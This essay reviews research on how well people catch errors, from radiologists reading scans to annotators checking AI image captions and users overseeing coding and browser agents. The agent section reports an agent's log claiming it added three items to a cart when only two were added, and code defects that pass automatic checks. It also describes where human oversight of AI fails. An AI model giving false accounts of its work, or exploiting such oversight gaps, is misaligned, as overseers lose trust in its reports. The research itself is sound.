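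The researchers think an imposed checklist interferes with a radiologist's own search method, while talking follows it. But they compared two groups of radiologists in separate experiments, and neither group was reading in the ordinary way. The checklist was probably worse than talking, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was worse than ordinary reading. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. Half said they would consider using one, and that half had been less accurate than the rest (0.64 versus 0.71).

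Radiologists also had to look away from the image to use the written list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, tried a spoken version with 20 radiologists and 64 chest X-rays. When the researchers added a nodule, the radiologists still became much more reluctant to report anything else. This makes sense if the problem is a raised decision criterion, because a checklist can direct a reader's eyes to the ribs but doesn't change how much evidence they need to report a fracture there.

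Students may have more to gain, since they have no established method to disrupt. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) gave 20 medical students a list of areas to check, with common pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses for each. Another 20 worked without it. On 13 chest X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the list found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for those without it. On three X-rays with a single abnormality, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

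Some of that gain may have come from students being more willing to write things down, because they earned points for the abnormalities they found and apparently lost none for false ones. Both groups called the test's two normal X-rays normal only about a third of the time, so there is no sign that the list caused more false alarms, but two images are too few to be sure.

Kok, Abed and Robben cite a study of heart and lung diagnosis in which doctors who checked their diagnosis against a list became more accurate, but only if they could re-examine the evidence. Someone checking an AI's text may therefore need the image in front of them as well as the text and a list.

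### Report templates

A report template works like a checklist that the radiologist has to fill in. In *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don’t Teach*, Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues (2012) introduced one for CT scans of the face at two American training programmes. At the first, trainees were required to use the template and used it for 85% of their reports. The share of scans with a missed finding rose from 15.7% in the year before to 27.2% in the six months after. At the second, trainees hardly ever used the template, and the share rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, which could be due to chance.

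These figures are weaker evidence against the template than they appear. Misses rose by about seven percentage points more at the first programme than at the second, and with this many scans even that difference could be due to chance. The researchers counted misses using the corrections that supervisors added to reports, and supervisors may have become stricter once they had a standard list of what a report should contain. Still, half of the 18 trainees surveyed said the template hindered their search, and the results give no evidence that it reduced misses.

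Tucker Johnson and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic got the opposite result with CT scans of the blood vessels of the head and neck. In *Structured Head and Neck CT Angiography Reporting Reduces Resident Revision Rates* (2018), they tested a template built around the critical findings trainees should look for on every such scan. Radiology Business reports that the share of trainees' reports needing revision fell by 50%. A list may suit this examination better because it has a limited number of named arteries to check, while a scan of the face can show many kinds of incidental finding. But this explanation is a guess, because both studies compared reports from before and after a change.

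*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) reports a small trial that combined a checklist with AI. Fourteen radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays, some of whom also give a first opinion on them) interpreted five bone and joint examinations with an AI's heatmap, then interpreted the same five again with the heatmap and a checklist. Eleven scored the same both times, and three scored worse with the checklist.

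The trial could not have shown whether such a checklist helps people catch the AI's mistakes, which is the main benefit one would want from it. The AI was right on only 57% of the wider set of images, but the researchers used only examinations it had got right. If the checklist encouraged participants to disagree with the AI, it could therefore only make their answers less accurate.

### Forms that an AI has already filled in

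*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reporting while an eye tracker recorded where readers looked. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students each read 35 chest X-rays taken at the bedside in intensive care. They first typed reports in their own words. At least two weeks later they read the same X-rays using a structured form, and after another break they used the form already filled in by an AI, whose answers they could change.

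The form had eight entries. One was for an enlarged heart and one for congestion in the lungs, and the other six covered fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas and partly collapsed tissue on each side. The researchers compared the answers with the majority view of six experts, using a measure called kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| | Free text | Structured form | Form pre-filled by AI |
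|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, four novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, four more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Time looking at the report, all readers | 11.4 s | 4.8 s | 3.6 s |

The empty form saved a lot of time without making the readers more accurate. It might save less in hospitals where radiologists dictate, because dictating free text is faster than typing it. Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting directs attention towards the image, and the X-ray's share of looking time did rise, from 61% with free text to 70% with the empty form. But readers spent fewer seconds looking at the X-ray, and novices spent over two thirds less time on it with the pre-filled form than with free text.

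The AI alone scored 0.81 and the readers who used it scored 0.71, so on average their edits to the pre-filled forms lowered their agreement with the experts. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it.

This result doesn't show that people should simply accept the form, because readers were scored only on the eight entries that the experts had also filled in. The form used in the experiment had no space for a pneumothorax, a broken bone or any other abnormality. With both versions of the form, readers also tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. A nodule behind the left collarbone lies near the top of the lung, where these readers looked less. They would have had nowhere to record it, and missing it would not have lowered their score.

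The AI probably caused the improvement from 0.60 to 0.71. Practice could have helped, since the pre-filled form always came last, but the readers had not improved between the first session and the second. The results therefore suggest that a pre-filled form helps people answer the questions on it but leads them to pay less attention to anything else.

### Searching in a fixed order

Radiology textbooks often advise students to inspect a chest X-ray in a fixed order, for example the windpipe first and the bones last. The idea is that a fixed order leads students to cover the whole image, and that covering the whole image reduces misses. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tested both claims in *Systematic viewing in radiology*.

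The researchers first tracked the eyes of 11 students, 10 trainees and nine radiologists. On five normal chest X-rays, the radiologists followed a slightly more consistent order than the students but looked at less of the image. Their eyes landed on 50% of the squares in a grid, compared with 63% for the students. They also took half as long and were at least as accurate. Within each level of experience, people who covered more of the image were not more accurate. Since these X-rays had no abnormalities to miss, the accuracy results reflect only false alarms.

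The second experiment addressed misses directly. Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to one of three half-hour video lessons. The lessons taught the same diseases but different ways of looking. One group learned a fixed order, another learned to divide the image into nine squares and inspect each one, and the third learned to look at whatever caught their attention. They then searched 22 X-rays with 54 abnormalities:

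| Lesson | Share of image covered | Abnormalities found | Time before looking at an abnormality | Viewing time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at whatever stands out | 59.7% | 47% | 6.7 s | 47 s |
| Fixed order | 64.6% | 45% | 12.0 s | 60 s |
| Cover all nine squares | 66.7% | 39% | 10.6 s | 51 s |

The students who learned to cover everything found the fewest abnormalities. Kok and colleagues suggest that the squares cut across the anatomy, so keeping track of them distracted the students from searching. Teaching a fixed order made no clear difference to the number found. Students taught the order did two points worse, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the lesson is unlikely to have helped by more than about four points.

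In this test, teaching students a fixed search order in one short session made little difference to how consistently they searched. On a scale where 1 means a completely different route on every image, students who had learned the order scored 0.87 and the others 0.89. The trained students tended to abandon the order when something obvious caught their eye. Students who had practised for months might do better.

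Other evidence is limited but consistent with this. Of the 22 articles that van der Gijp and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Kok's group tested whether teaching a search strategy improves performance. Waite and colleagues describe another study, in which students who had learned systematic viewing inspected more of each chest X-ray but interpreted it no better. Outside medicine, *An investigation of feed-forward and feedback eye movement training* reports that gaze training for a military exercise in virtual reality changed people's eye movements without measurably improving their performance.

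The likely reason is that people often look at an abnormality on an X-ray without detecting it. Kok and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked at abnormalities for up to five seconds, and novices for up to eight, without reporting them. In one study that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, people covered no more of a chest X-ray in the first 10 seconds than a computer that scanned it at random. They covered more after that, but this did not significantly improve their detection of nodules.

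A fixed way of scrolling through a CT has a better chance of reducing misses than a fixed route around an X-ray. Van der Gijp and colleagues note that better readers covered more of the scan in two studies of chest CT, one of them Rubin's, while experts covered less than novices in two studies of chest X-rays. But the researchers call for randomised trials before anyone teaches fixed scrolling as a remedy.

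### Showing people where they have looked

People remember poorly where they have looked, as Melissa Võ and colleagues (2016) found in the scene experiment described earlier, so they need some record of their gaze to correct their own search. Wu and Wolfe describe a follow-up in which a moving window highlighted the spot where people were looking as they searched, but this barely improved their memory. Radiologists' accounts of their own method are also unreliable. Most say they view images in a fixed order, according to Kok and colleagues, but several eye-tracking studies have failed to find one.

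An eye tracker could help in two ways by recording where readers look. It could show them which parts of the image they have not looked at, to prevent search errors, or which places they looked at for a long time without reporting anything, to prevent decision errors.

Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested eye-tracking feedback in 1990. Radiologists searched chest X-rays for small tumours, and a computer then circled each place where their gaze had rested for more than a second. The radiologists looked again and could change their answers. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) reports that true detections rose by 20% and false alarms fell by 27%, compared with a second look without circles. A change in how readily the radiologists reported tumours can't explain this, because it would have moved both numbers in the same direction.

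The circles worked partly because readers looked longer at tumours they missed, for an average of 2.4 seconds, than at tumour-free places they correctly left unmarked, for an average of 0.5 seconds. A one-second threshold therefore picks out many of the missed tumours and excludes most of the normal lung.

The circle itself also seems to help. In a second study, Krupinski and colleagues circled likely places without using any gaze data, and performance still improved by 21%. For the 1993 paper, they showed five trainees X-rays with very faint tumours. Half of the places they asked about contained a tumour, so the cue didn't reveal the answer. With 15 seconds to search freely, the trainees did no better than guessing (an ROC area of 0.50). They reached 0.61 when two lines on a blank screen showed them beforehand where to look, and 0.77 when a circle also stayed on the X-ray. Krupinski and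 colleagues think the circle keeps nearby anatomy from distracting the viewer.

But shutting things out can also lead to misses. In another of their experiments, trainees were worse at detecting tumours just outside the circle than inside it. An AI's box might likewise make people more likely to miss an abnormality beside it that the AI left unmarked.

The first kind of feedback, which shows people where they have or have not looked, has done much worse. Drew and Williams (2017) tested it in six experiments in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. They expected fewer misses or faster searches but found no reliable benefit. In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) marked the areas people had already searched so that the unsearched areas would stand out, and this did not help either.

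The difference makes sense because only about 30% of the missed nodules in Kundel's 1978 study were search errors. Coverage feedback could not have prevented the other misses, and even if it had sent readers to the nodules they had skipped, they would still have had to recognise them. Most unsearched areas also contain nothing, and readers often have good reason to skip them. Wu and Wolfe therefore think it would be foolish to make readers look at every part of an image before moving on. They suggest that an AI might learn where abnormalities can occur, so that the warnings cover only those areas.

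In *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning*, Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of feedback. 78 students practised finding nodules on 16 chest X-rays. After each X-ray, a third of the students saw the areas they had looked at, a third saw only the areas they had looked at for more than a second, and a third saw neither. On a later test without feedback, the groups scored 65%, 60% and 69% respectively. The differences could be due to chance, and there is no sign that either display helped.

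Coverage feedback had almost nothing to correct in this experiment. The students viewed X-rays with nodules about 1,000 times during practice and the final test, and they failed to look at the nodule only three times. The long-look display addressed the right problem, but only four of the 26 students who saw it said they had used it to think about their decisions.

This is compatible with the 1990 result. Kundel's radiologists could use the circles to change their answers on the same image, while Kok and colleagues tested whether students had learned something they could apply to new images. The students also had little knowledge to help them reconsider a doubtful spot.

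A hospital could adapt Kundel's method to AI drafts by using an eye tracker to list the places the radiologist looked at for a long time but the report doesn't mention. If the radiologist had stared at the spot behind the man's collarbone and moved on, they would see it on the list and could look again. The one-second threshold would need to be reconsidered for CT, since the radiologists in DiGirolamo's study looked at the nodules they missed for far less than a second on average.

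### A checklist for an AI's draft

A hospital without eye trackers could still use some of these results in a short checklist. The radiologist would complete the first three steps before opening the draft:

| Step | Tested or untested? |
|---|---|
| 1. With the draft closed, search the image for anything abnormal, not only what the referring doctor asked about. | Tested without AI. A broader instruction sharply reduced misses in Williams's experiments. |
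| 2. Check places that readers tend to neglect, such as the tops of the lungs, the bones and the soft tissue. | Tested without AI, with mixed results. A list helped students on X-rays with several abnormalities, but radiologists did worse with one than when they described their search aloud. |
| 3. Write down every finding, including doubtful ones. | Tested with AI answers, but not with written drafts. Veterinary radiologists who answered first followed the AI less, but were no more accurate overall. |
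| 4. Open the draft and check each statement against the image. | Untested as a checklist step. |
| 5. Look again at each finding in the notes that the draft omits, and decide from the image whether to add it. | Untested. Kundel's circles, which also sent readers back to doubtful places, helped. |

The checklist as a whole is also untested. It doesn't include an instruction to cover every part of the image, because the students who learned to do that found the fewest abnormalities. It is short because radiologists found Berbaum's list tedious. The second step comes after a free search so that it interferes less with the radiologist's own method. The first three steps amount to a full reading, so the draft would save time mainly on writing.

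On the man's X-ray, the radiologist might notice a faint round spot in the second step and write "behind left collarbone, possibly a scar". The draft then correctly describes an enlarged heart and a little fluid but doesn't mention the spot. The radiologist could easily let such a doubtful finding go, but because of the note they have to look at the spot again and decide. If they don't notice the nodule in the first two steps, the rest of the checklist won't help, because neither the notes nor the draft will mention it.

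## How well do people check AI descriptions of everyday images and the work of AI agents?

Outside medicine, paid annotators do much of the systematic checking of what VLMs write about images. Researchers have them mark the errors in a model's text, and developers then use the marked text to test software meant to find such errors automatically. These datasets also give some idea of how well people check.

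### How often annotators agree

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five VLMs wrote 18,400 of the answers. People wrote another 400, each with a deliberate mistake, and the researchers translated each one into the other three languages, making 1,600 in total. Many of the images show something odd, such as a cat with three legs, and some questions ask about things that aren't in the image. Three annotators, mostly European university students, independently judged each answer and highlighted any part the image did not support.

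To measure how often annotators agreed that an answer contained an error, Mickus and colleagues used a version of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. For a yes-or-no judgement it works out as

α = 1 − 2D,

where D is the share of pairs of annotators who disagree. Perfect agreement gives 1, and tossing coins gives 0. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the share of answers with a split verdict is 1.5 × D:

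| Where the answers came from | Alpha | Pairs that agree | Answers with a split verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM answers picked at random | 0.41 | 71% | 44% |
| VLM answers that another AI had picked as likely to show particular errors | 0.46 | 73% | 41% |
| People's deliberate mistakes | 0.57 | 79% | 32% |

Agreement was lowest on the random VLM answers. The lower rate of errors there can't fully explain this, because this version of alpha does not fall just because errors are rare. If all three annotators had left the answers without errors unmarked, they would have agreed on most of the dataset.

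A more likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are often debatable. The people who wrote deliberate mistakes had instructions to include one type of error per answer and to make sure an annotator could find it from the image. A VLM might write that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand, which the image neither shows nor rules out. Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark such claims but accept reasonable inferences, such as that a street with the Eiffel Tower behind it is in Paris, and people will disagree about which inferences are reasonable. Annotators may also have overlooked more of the models' mistakes than of the deliberate ones, and the agreement scores can't separate the two explanations.

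Agreement depended even more on which model wrote the text. Alpha was 0.50 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.30 for those from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

Annotators could also agree that an answer was wrong but disagree about which part was wrong. In one example, the model was asked what the black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as invented, but one highlighted the entire answer and the other two highlighted different parts of it.

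### How many deliberate mistakes did they miss?

Agreement between annotators doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because three annotators who all overlook the same error agree perfectly. But every answer written by a person was supposed to contain a mistake, so the agreement score for those answers does put an upper limit on how well the annotators can have done.

They split on 32% of these answers. In each split, at least one of the three had marked nothing, so at least 11% of all the judgements were misses. The true figure is higher if all three sometimes missed the same mistake. If each annotator misses a share m of the mistakes and the correlation between their misses is r, then

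D = 2m(1 − m)(1 − r).

For the deliberate mistakes, D is 0.215. If two annotators' misses are uncorrelated, the miss rate m is 12%. If the correlation is 0.5, close to the estimates for pairs of radiologists looking for lung nodules, m is 31%. The annotators therefore probably caught between 70% and 90% of the deliberate mistakes, and the published agreement score isn't enough to narrow that range further.

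Even this range is uncertain. An annotator who highlighted a harmless phrase but missed the real mistake still counts as having found an error, which inflates the catch rate. Translation may also have removed some mistakes, which would make the rate look too low, although people corrected the translations by hand. Catch rates for the VLMs' own errors could well be lower, since nobody designed those errors to be discoverable.

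SHEEP also does not measure omissions. The annotators judged whether each answer was true of the image, not whether it covered everything important. Under this standard, "There is a cat" would be correct for a photograph of a cat in front of a burning house.

### Adding reviewers

Other datasets add layers of review to catch what the first annotator missed. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected labels for about 104,000 sentences, most of them from VLM captions. They tested annotators on 100 images, kept the reliable annotators, and checked their work in batches of about 200 images. Several people voted on each sentence, and the votes of trusted annotators counted for more. If one trusted annotator or any two annotators called a sentence false, the researchers examined it themselves, because they consider hallucinations harder to detect reliably than correct statements.

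Like arbitration in breast screening, this last step can remove false alarms but seldom recovers an error that every annotator overlooked.

Saito and colleagues re-examined 539 sentences and found that 97% of the labels were right, but the annotators could still have missed a large share of the errors. About 15% of the sentences from captioning models were labeled "incorrect". If the 3% of labels that were wrong were all overlooked errors, 18% of the sentences would really be false, and the annotators would have missed a sixth of those. Only 6.5% of the sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-5 were labeled "incorrect", so with the same 3% of wrong labels, the annotators would have missed nearly a third of its errors. The wrong labels could also all have been false alarms, where a true sentence was labeled "incorrect", in which case the annotators missed nothing.

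Better models may also make errors that are harder to spot. When a smaller version of GPT-5 classified sentences as true or false, its area under the ROC curve was 0.82 for captions from an older model, ShareGPT, and 0.64 for captions from GPT-5. If people have the same difficulty, a better model's errors will be harder for them to spot as well as rarer.

For *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) required annotators to explain the error in each false sentence and draw a box around the part of the image it concerned. A reviewer corrected the result, and further reviewers inspected random samples. Having to draw the box should discourage people from flagging a sentence on a vague suspicion. But Gao and colleagues do not report how many mistakes each layer of review corrected, which would have been the closest thing to a catch rate.

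Their annotators also worked under unusual conditions. For the training part of the dataset, an AI had already discarded sentences that seemed accurate, and only 7.3% of the remaining sentences had no error. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so these annotators probably caught a larger share of them than someone checking a good model's ordinary output would.

### Paying people to find errors

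Longer descriptions are harder to check. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct 1,000 captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. The captions averaged more than 200 words. Annotators cross-checked the work, and any batch below a 97% acceptance threshold went back for revision. The researchers paid 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 yuan for a clean one, partly to encourage thorough checking.

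The bonus gives annotators a reason to look harder, but it also rewards them for guessing when they are unsure, so it may only lower their threshold for calling something an error. The cross-checks should have removed some of the resulting false alarms.

The bonus also applies per caption, so annotators earn nothing extra for finding a second error. Film-frame captions with errors averaged about 3.5 errors each. Radiologists are less likely to report a second abnormality after finding a first, even without a bonus that rewards only the first.

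### Staying alert over 770 words

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest captions. It includes a reference description for each of 1,038 crowded images, such as software screens, dense documents and scientific diagrams. The descriptions average 770 words, and the longest is 3,461. Reading 770 words at a normal speed takes about three minutes, not counting time spent looking at the image.

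Three AI models drafted the captions, criticised and rewrote each other's versions, and voted for the best one. The researchers discarded the image if the models disagreed, so people checked only captions that all three models had endorsed.

The annotators reported that the drafts were surprisingly sophisticated and needed little restructuring, but they found it hard to stay vigilant and verify the fine detail. One draft described the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork. Another described a pig as "outside the pen" when it was in the doorway. The models tended to invent objects in dark or blurred parts of an image.

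These are only the errors the annotators caught. Without planted errors, there is no way to tell how many others they approved. The selection also made their job harder in one respect, because any remaining error had already got past three models. The annotators knew the drafts were usually good, and the text contained few clues about where to look.

### Confident checks of faulty code

Measuring how often people catch errors requires knowing where the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted errors for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), though in code rather than in descriptions of images. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each worked with an AI coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code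 passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

People found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The agent's code was faulty in two thirds of the tasks, so if errors are harder to catch when they are rare, people might catch a smaller share of the defects from an agent that seldom fails.

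More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects were planted.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. These ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when they had caught it and 3.5 when they had missed it. However, they gave the ratings afterwards, and someone who has just found a bug has good reason to feel thorough. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

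After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people how well their solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of this. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.2 to 4.1.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall the catch rate was about the same before a visible failure as after one. I would want a larger experiment before using this result to schedule warnings.

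Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Overall, their eyes made fewer stops per minute on the tasks where they caught the defect. But among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the eyes made more stops per minute on the task where they caught it. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that general eye movements are not a reliable sign of good checking. These measures don't show which lines of code the eyes rested on, so researchers can't use them to sort the misses into search, recognition and decision errors.

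People's actions on the computer are a rough substitute. Some people made only generic checks, and some never ran a test that could have exposed the defect. Others had evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, which is closest to a decision error.

### Following an agent on the screen

Checking the work of an agent that operates a web browser partly involves looking at images. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of one such agent, Magentic-UI. The agent keeps a written log of its plan and actions alongside screenshots of the pages it visits, so a user can check the log against the screenshots.

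In the first study, people used the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. These figures combine how often the agent went wrong with how often the person failed to correct it, so they are not miss rates.

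The failed pizza order shows how people can rely on an agent's log instead of checking its work. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it. The browser showed only two. This error should have been easy to catch, because the log gave both the place to check and the number to expect.

The recipe task had a kind of error that is harder to notice. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the heading was visible. A log of an agent's actions has no entry for a page it didn't read, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend showing users which sources the agent did not investigate and what it looked for but did not find.

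The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. An agent with a sensible plan can still get the answer wrong by misreading one page, and a summary of the plan doesn't show the mistake.

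For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. They report its effects as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 |

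People found errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, which could have been too few to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a problem, because people who are sure an answer is right have little reason to check it again.

Errors were also hard to define. Some people changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent was working, and one noticed a mistake but considered it acceptable. Measuring a catch rate requires a fixed standard for what counts as an error, which is easier to set for the number of items in a cart than for a request that is still changing.

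A person working with an AI may not do better than the stronger of the two would alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did worse than that.

### When the reader cannot see the image

A blind person who photographs the inside of a fridge and asks a VLM what is there cannot compare the answer with the picture. They can judge whether the description is plausible, ask the same model again, try another model or ask a sighted person. They may also remember what they bought yesterday, or be able to pick up a carton and feel it.

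Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a description is accurate. Saito and colleagues paired sentences from captions with unrelated images and measured the probability a language model assigned to the wording. The model assigned higher probabilities to the false sentences than to the true ones. This makes sense if VLMs often make mistakes by describing what is usually true instead of what the image shows.

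Wang and colleagues showed that an error in a caption can be undetectable from the text alone. One AI planted errors in correct captions, and a second AI looked for them without seeing the images. The researchers removed the errors that the second AI found and had the first AI try again. After two rounds, the captions still contained errors that the second AI could not detect. The researchers selected for such errors, so this doesn't show how common they are in ordinary captions. But a person who has only the text is in the same position as the second AI.

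Asking a model to check its own description may not help much either. In Saito's tests, GPT-4o's area under the ROC curve was 0.76 when checking captions from ShareGPT but only 0.58 when checking its own, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A different model is a better choice but still unreliable. When Wang and colleagues asked a range of VLMs to mark the real errors in Gemini's long captions, the best found 16% of the wrong words, and only 15% of the words it marked were wrong. Newer models may do better. These tests also required marking the exact words, which is harder than answering a direct question such as "Is there any milk?"

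Omissions are a separate problem, and *PerceptionRubrics* is the only one of these five datasets that counts them. It lists about four essential facts for each image, and a caption fails if it leaves out or misstates any of them. The most reliable of the 25 models got 96% of the individual facts right, but only 84% of its captions passed. That is about the pass rate to expect if each of four facts had a 4% chance of being wrong or missing. The images were unusually crowded, and an AI did the scoring, so the failure rate for ordinary photographs may differ.

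A person may discover that an AI description of the fridge is wrong when they reach for the milk and find juice. But if the description leaves out the mould on the strawberries, nothing prompts them to ask about it.

The way annotators clean up descriptions can make this worse. When Wei and colleagues' annotators could not identify something in a blurred part of an image, they preferred to delete the sentence rather than keep a vague phrase such as "a blurry object". The deletion matters little to a sighted reader, who still has the picture, but it removes a blind reader's only sign that something was there.

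## How does checking a model's output differ from reading a scan?

Most research on missed findings studies specialists searching scans for disease. Someone checking a VLM's caption or draft report does part of that work, but also does things radiologists seldom have to do. Some of these differences should help checkers catch a larger share of errors than the radiology results suggest, and others should make them catch a smaller share.

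### Checking a statement and searching an image

A statement in a draft gives the radiologist a place to look, which can help a great deal, as a circle around the spot did for trainees judging very faint tumours. People should therefore catch a larger share of unsupported statements than of omissions, if the two are equally visible. (They may still let false statements through when nearly all statements are true, as people do with mismatched identity photographs.)

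How much this helps depends on how many of the draft's faults are omissions. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, collected 255 changes from senior radiologists' revisions of trainees' reports on abdominal CT. Two thirds of the changes (171) added something the trainee had left out, which no sentence in the report had pointed to, and only 55 corrected something the trainee had written. Some of the reports came from night shifts, when trainees look mainly for urgent problems, and 184 of the changes had negligible clinical importance. An AI draft that tries to cover everything might need fewer additions.

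### Errors in plain sight

Many of a VLM's mistakes are about things anyone can see. Among the caption errors that Saito and colleagues collected, the most common type for many models was a wrong attribute, such as a colour or texture. Other errors included wrong counts and directions. A reader needs no medical training to notice that a caption mentions four chairs when the photograph shows three, but even a specialist can miss a nodule half hidden by a collarbone.

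People can still miss a finding that is visible, though. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 15 breast cancers that an AI had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for the AI's misses and 21 mm for the human misses. Fourteen radiologists who reviewed the cancers also rated the human misses "very visible" more often (26% of ratings, compared with 17%). With only 26 cancers, the difference in visibility could be due to chance, but the difference in size probably isn't. People evidently miss some cancers for reasons other than faintness.

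The same can happen with the chairs. Someone who has just read "four chairs" and sees chairs around a table may not count them.

### Who checks, and what counts as important

Almost everyone has practice looking at kitchens and streets, so a general reviewer may do as well as a specialist on images of them. Skill matters for specialised material, as it did for the programmers looking for planted code defects.

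Teaching reviewers about AI may not make up for a lack of independent judgement. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians had 20 hours of AI literacy training. Their accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations.

Caption reviewers also have a vaguer task. In breast screening, everyone agrees that the reader is looking for cancer. A reviewer deciding whether a caption leaves out anything important has no such agreed target, and may notice mould on the strawberries in a photo but consider it too minor to report. If the standard is what someone about to eat the strawberries would want to know, this counts as a miss and lowers the catch rate.

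People and AI models can also disagree about which errors are serious. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people treated a wrong colour in an image description as a severe error, while several models, including GPT-4o, still gave such descriptions high scores. A developer who asks a model to flag only serious errors could therefore miss some that people care about. Radiologists also disagree about severity once they move from screening to full reports, so the disagreement depends more on how broad the task is than on whether the images are medical.

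### Feedback and time

A biopsy can show a radiologist months later that a mammogram contained a cancer. But Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) point out in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* that American radiologists often don't carry out the further tests on women they recall, so they have few chances to find out who had cancer. Even the 58 radiologists in the study with enough cancers to analyse averaged only 26 mammograms with cancer over three years, or about one every six weeks.

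Follow-up scans are rare as well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied 35,896 patients whose first scan for a blood clot in the lungs was read with AI. Only 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. In cases where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot. That doesn't prove the radiologist was wrong the first time, because treatment may have dissolved the clot.

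A second person can immediately check a count of the chairs in a photograph, so feedback on everyday images could be faster and cheaper than in medicine. But this feedback may not improve people's judgement. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a practice set with immediate feedback and then a second set. On the second set, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher, but their specificity was 18.5% lower and the area under the ROC curve also fell. They had mainly become more willing to recall women, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

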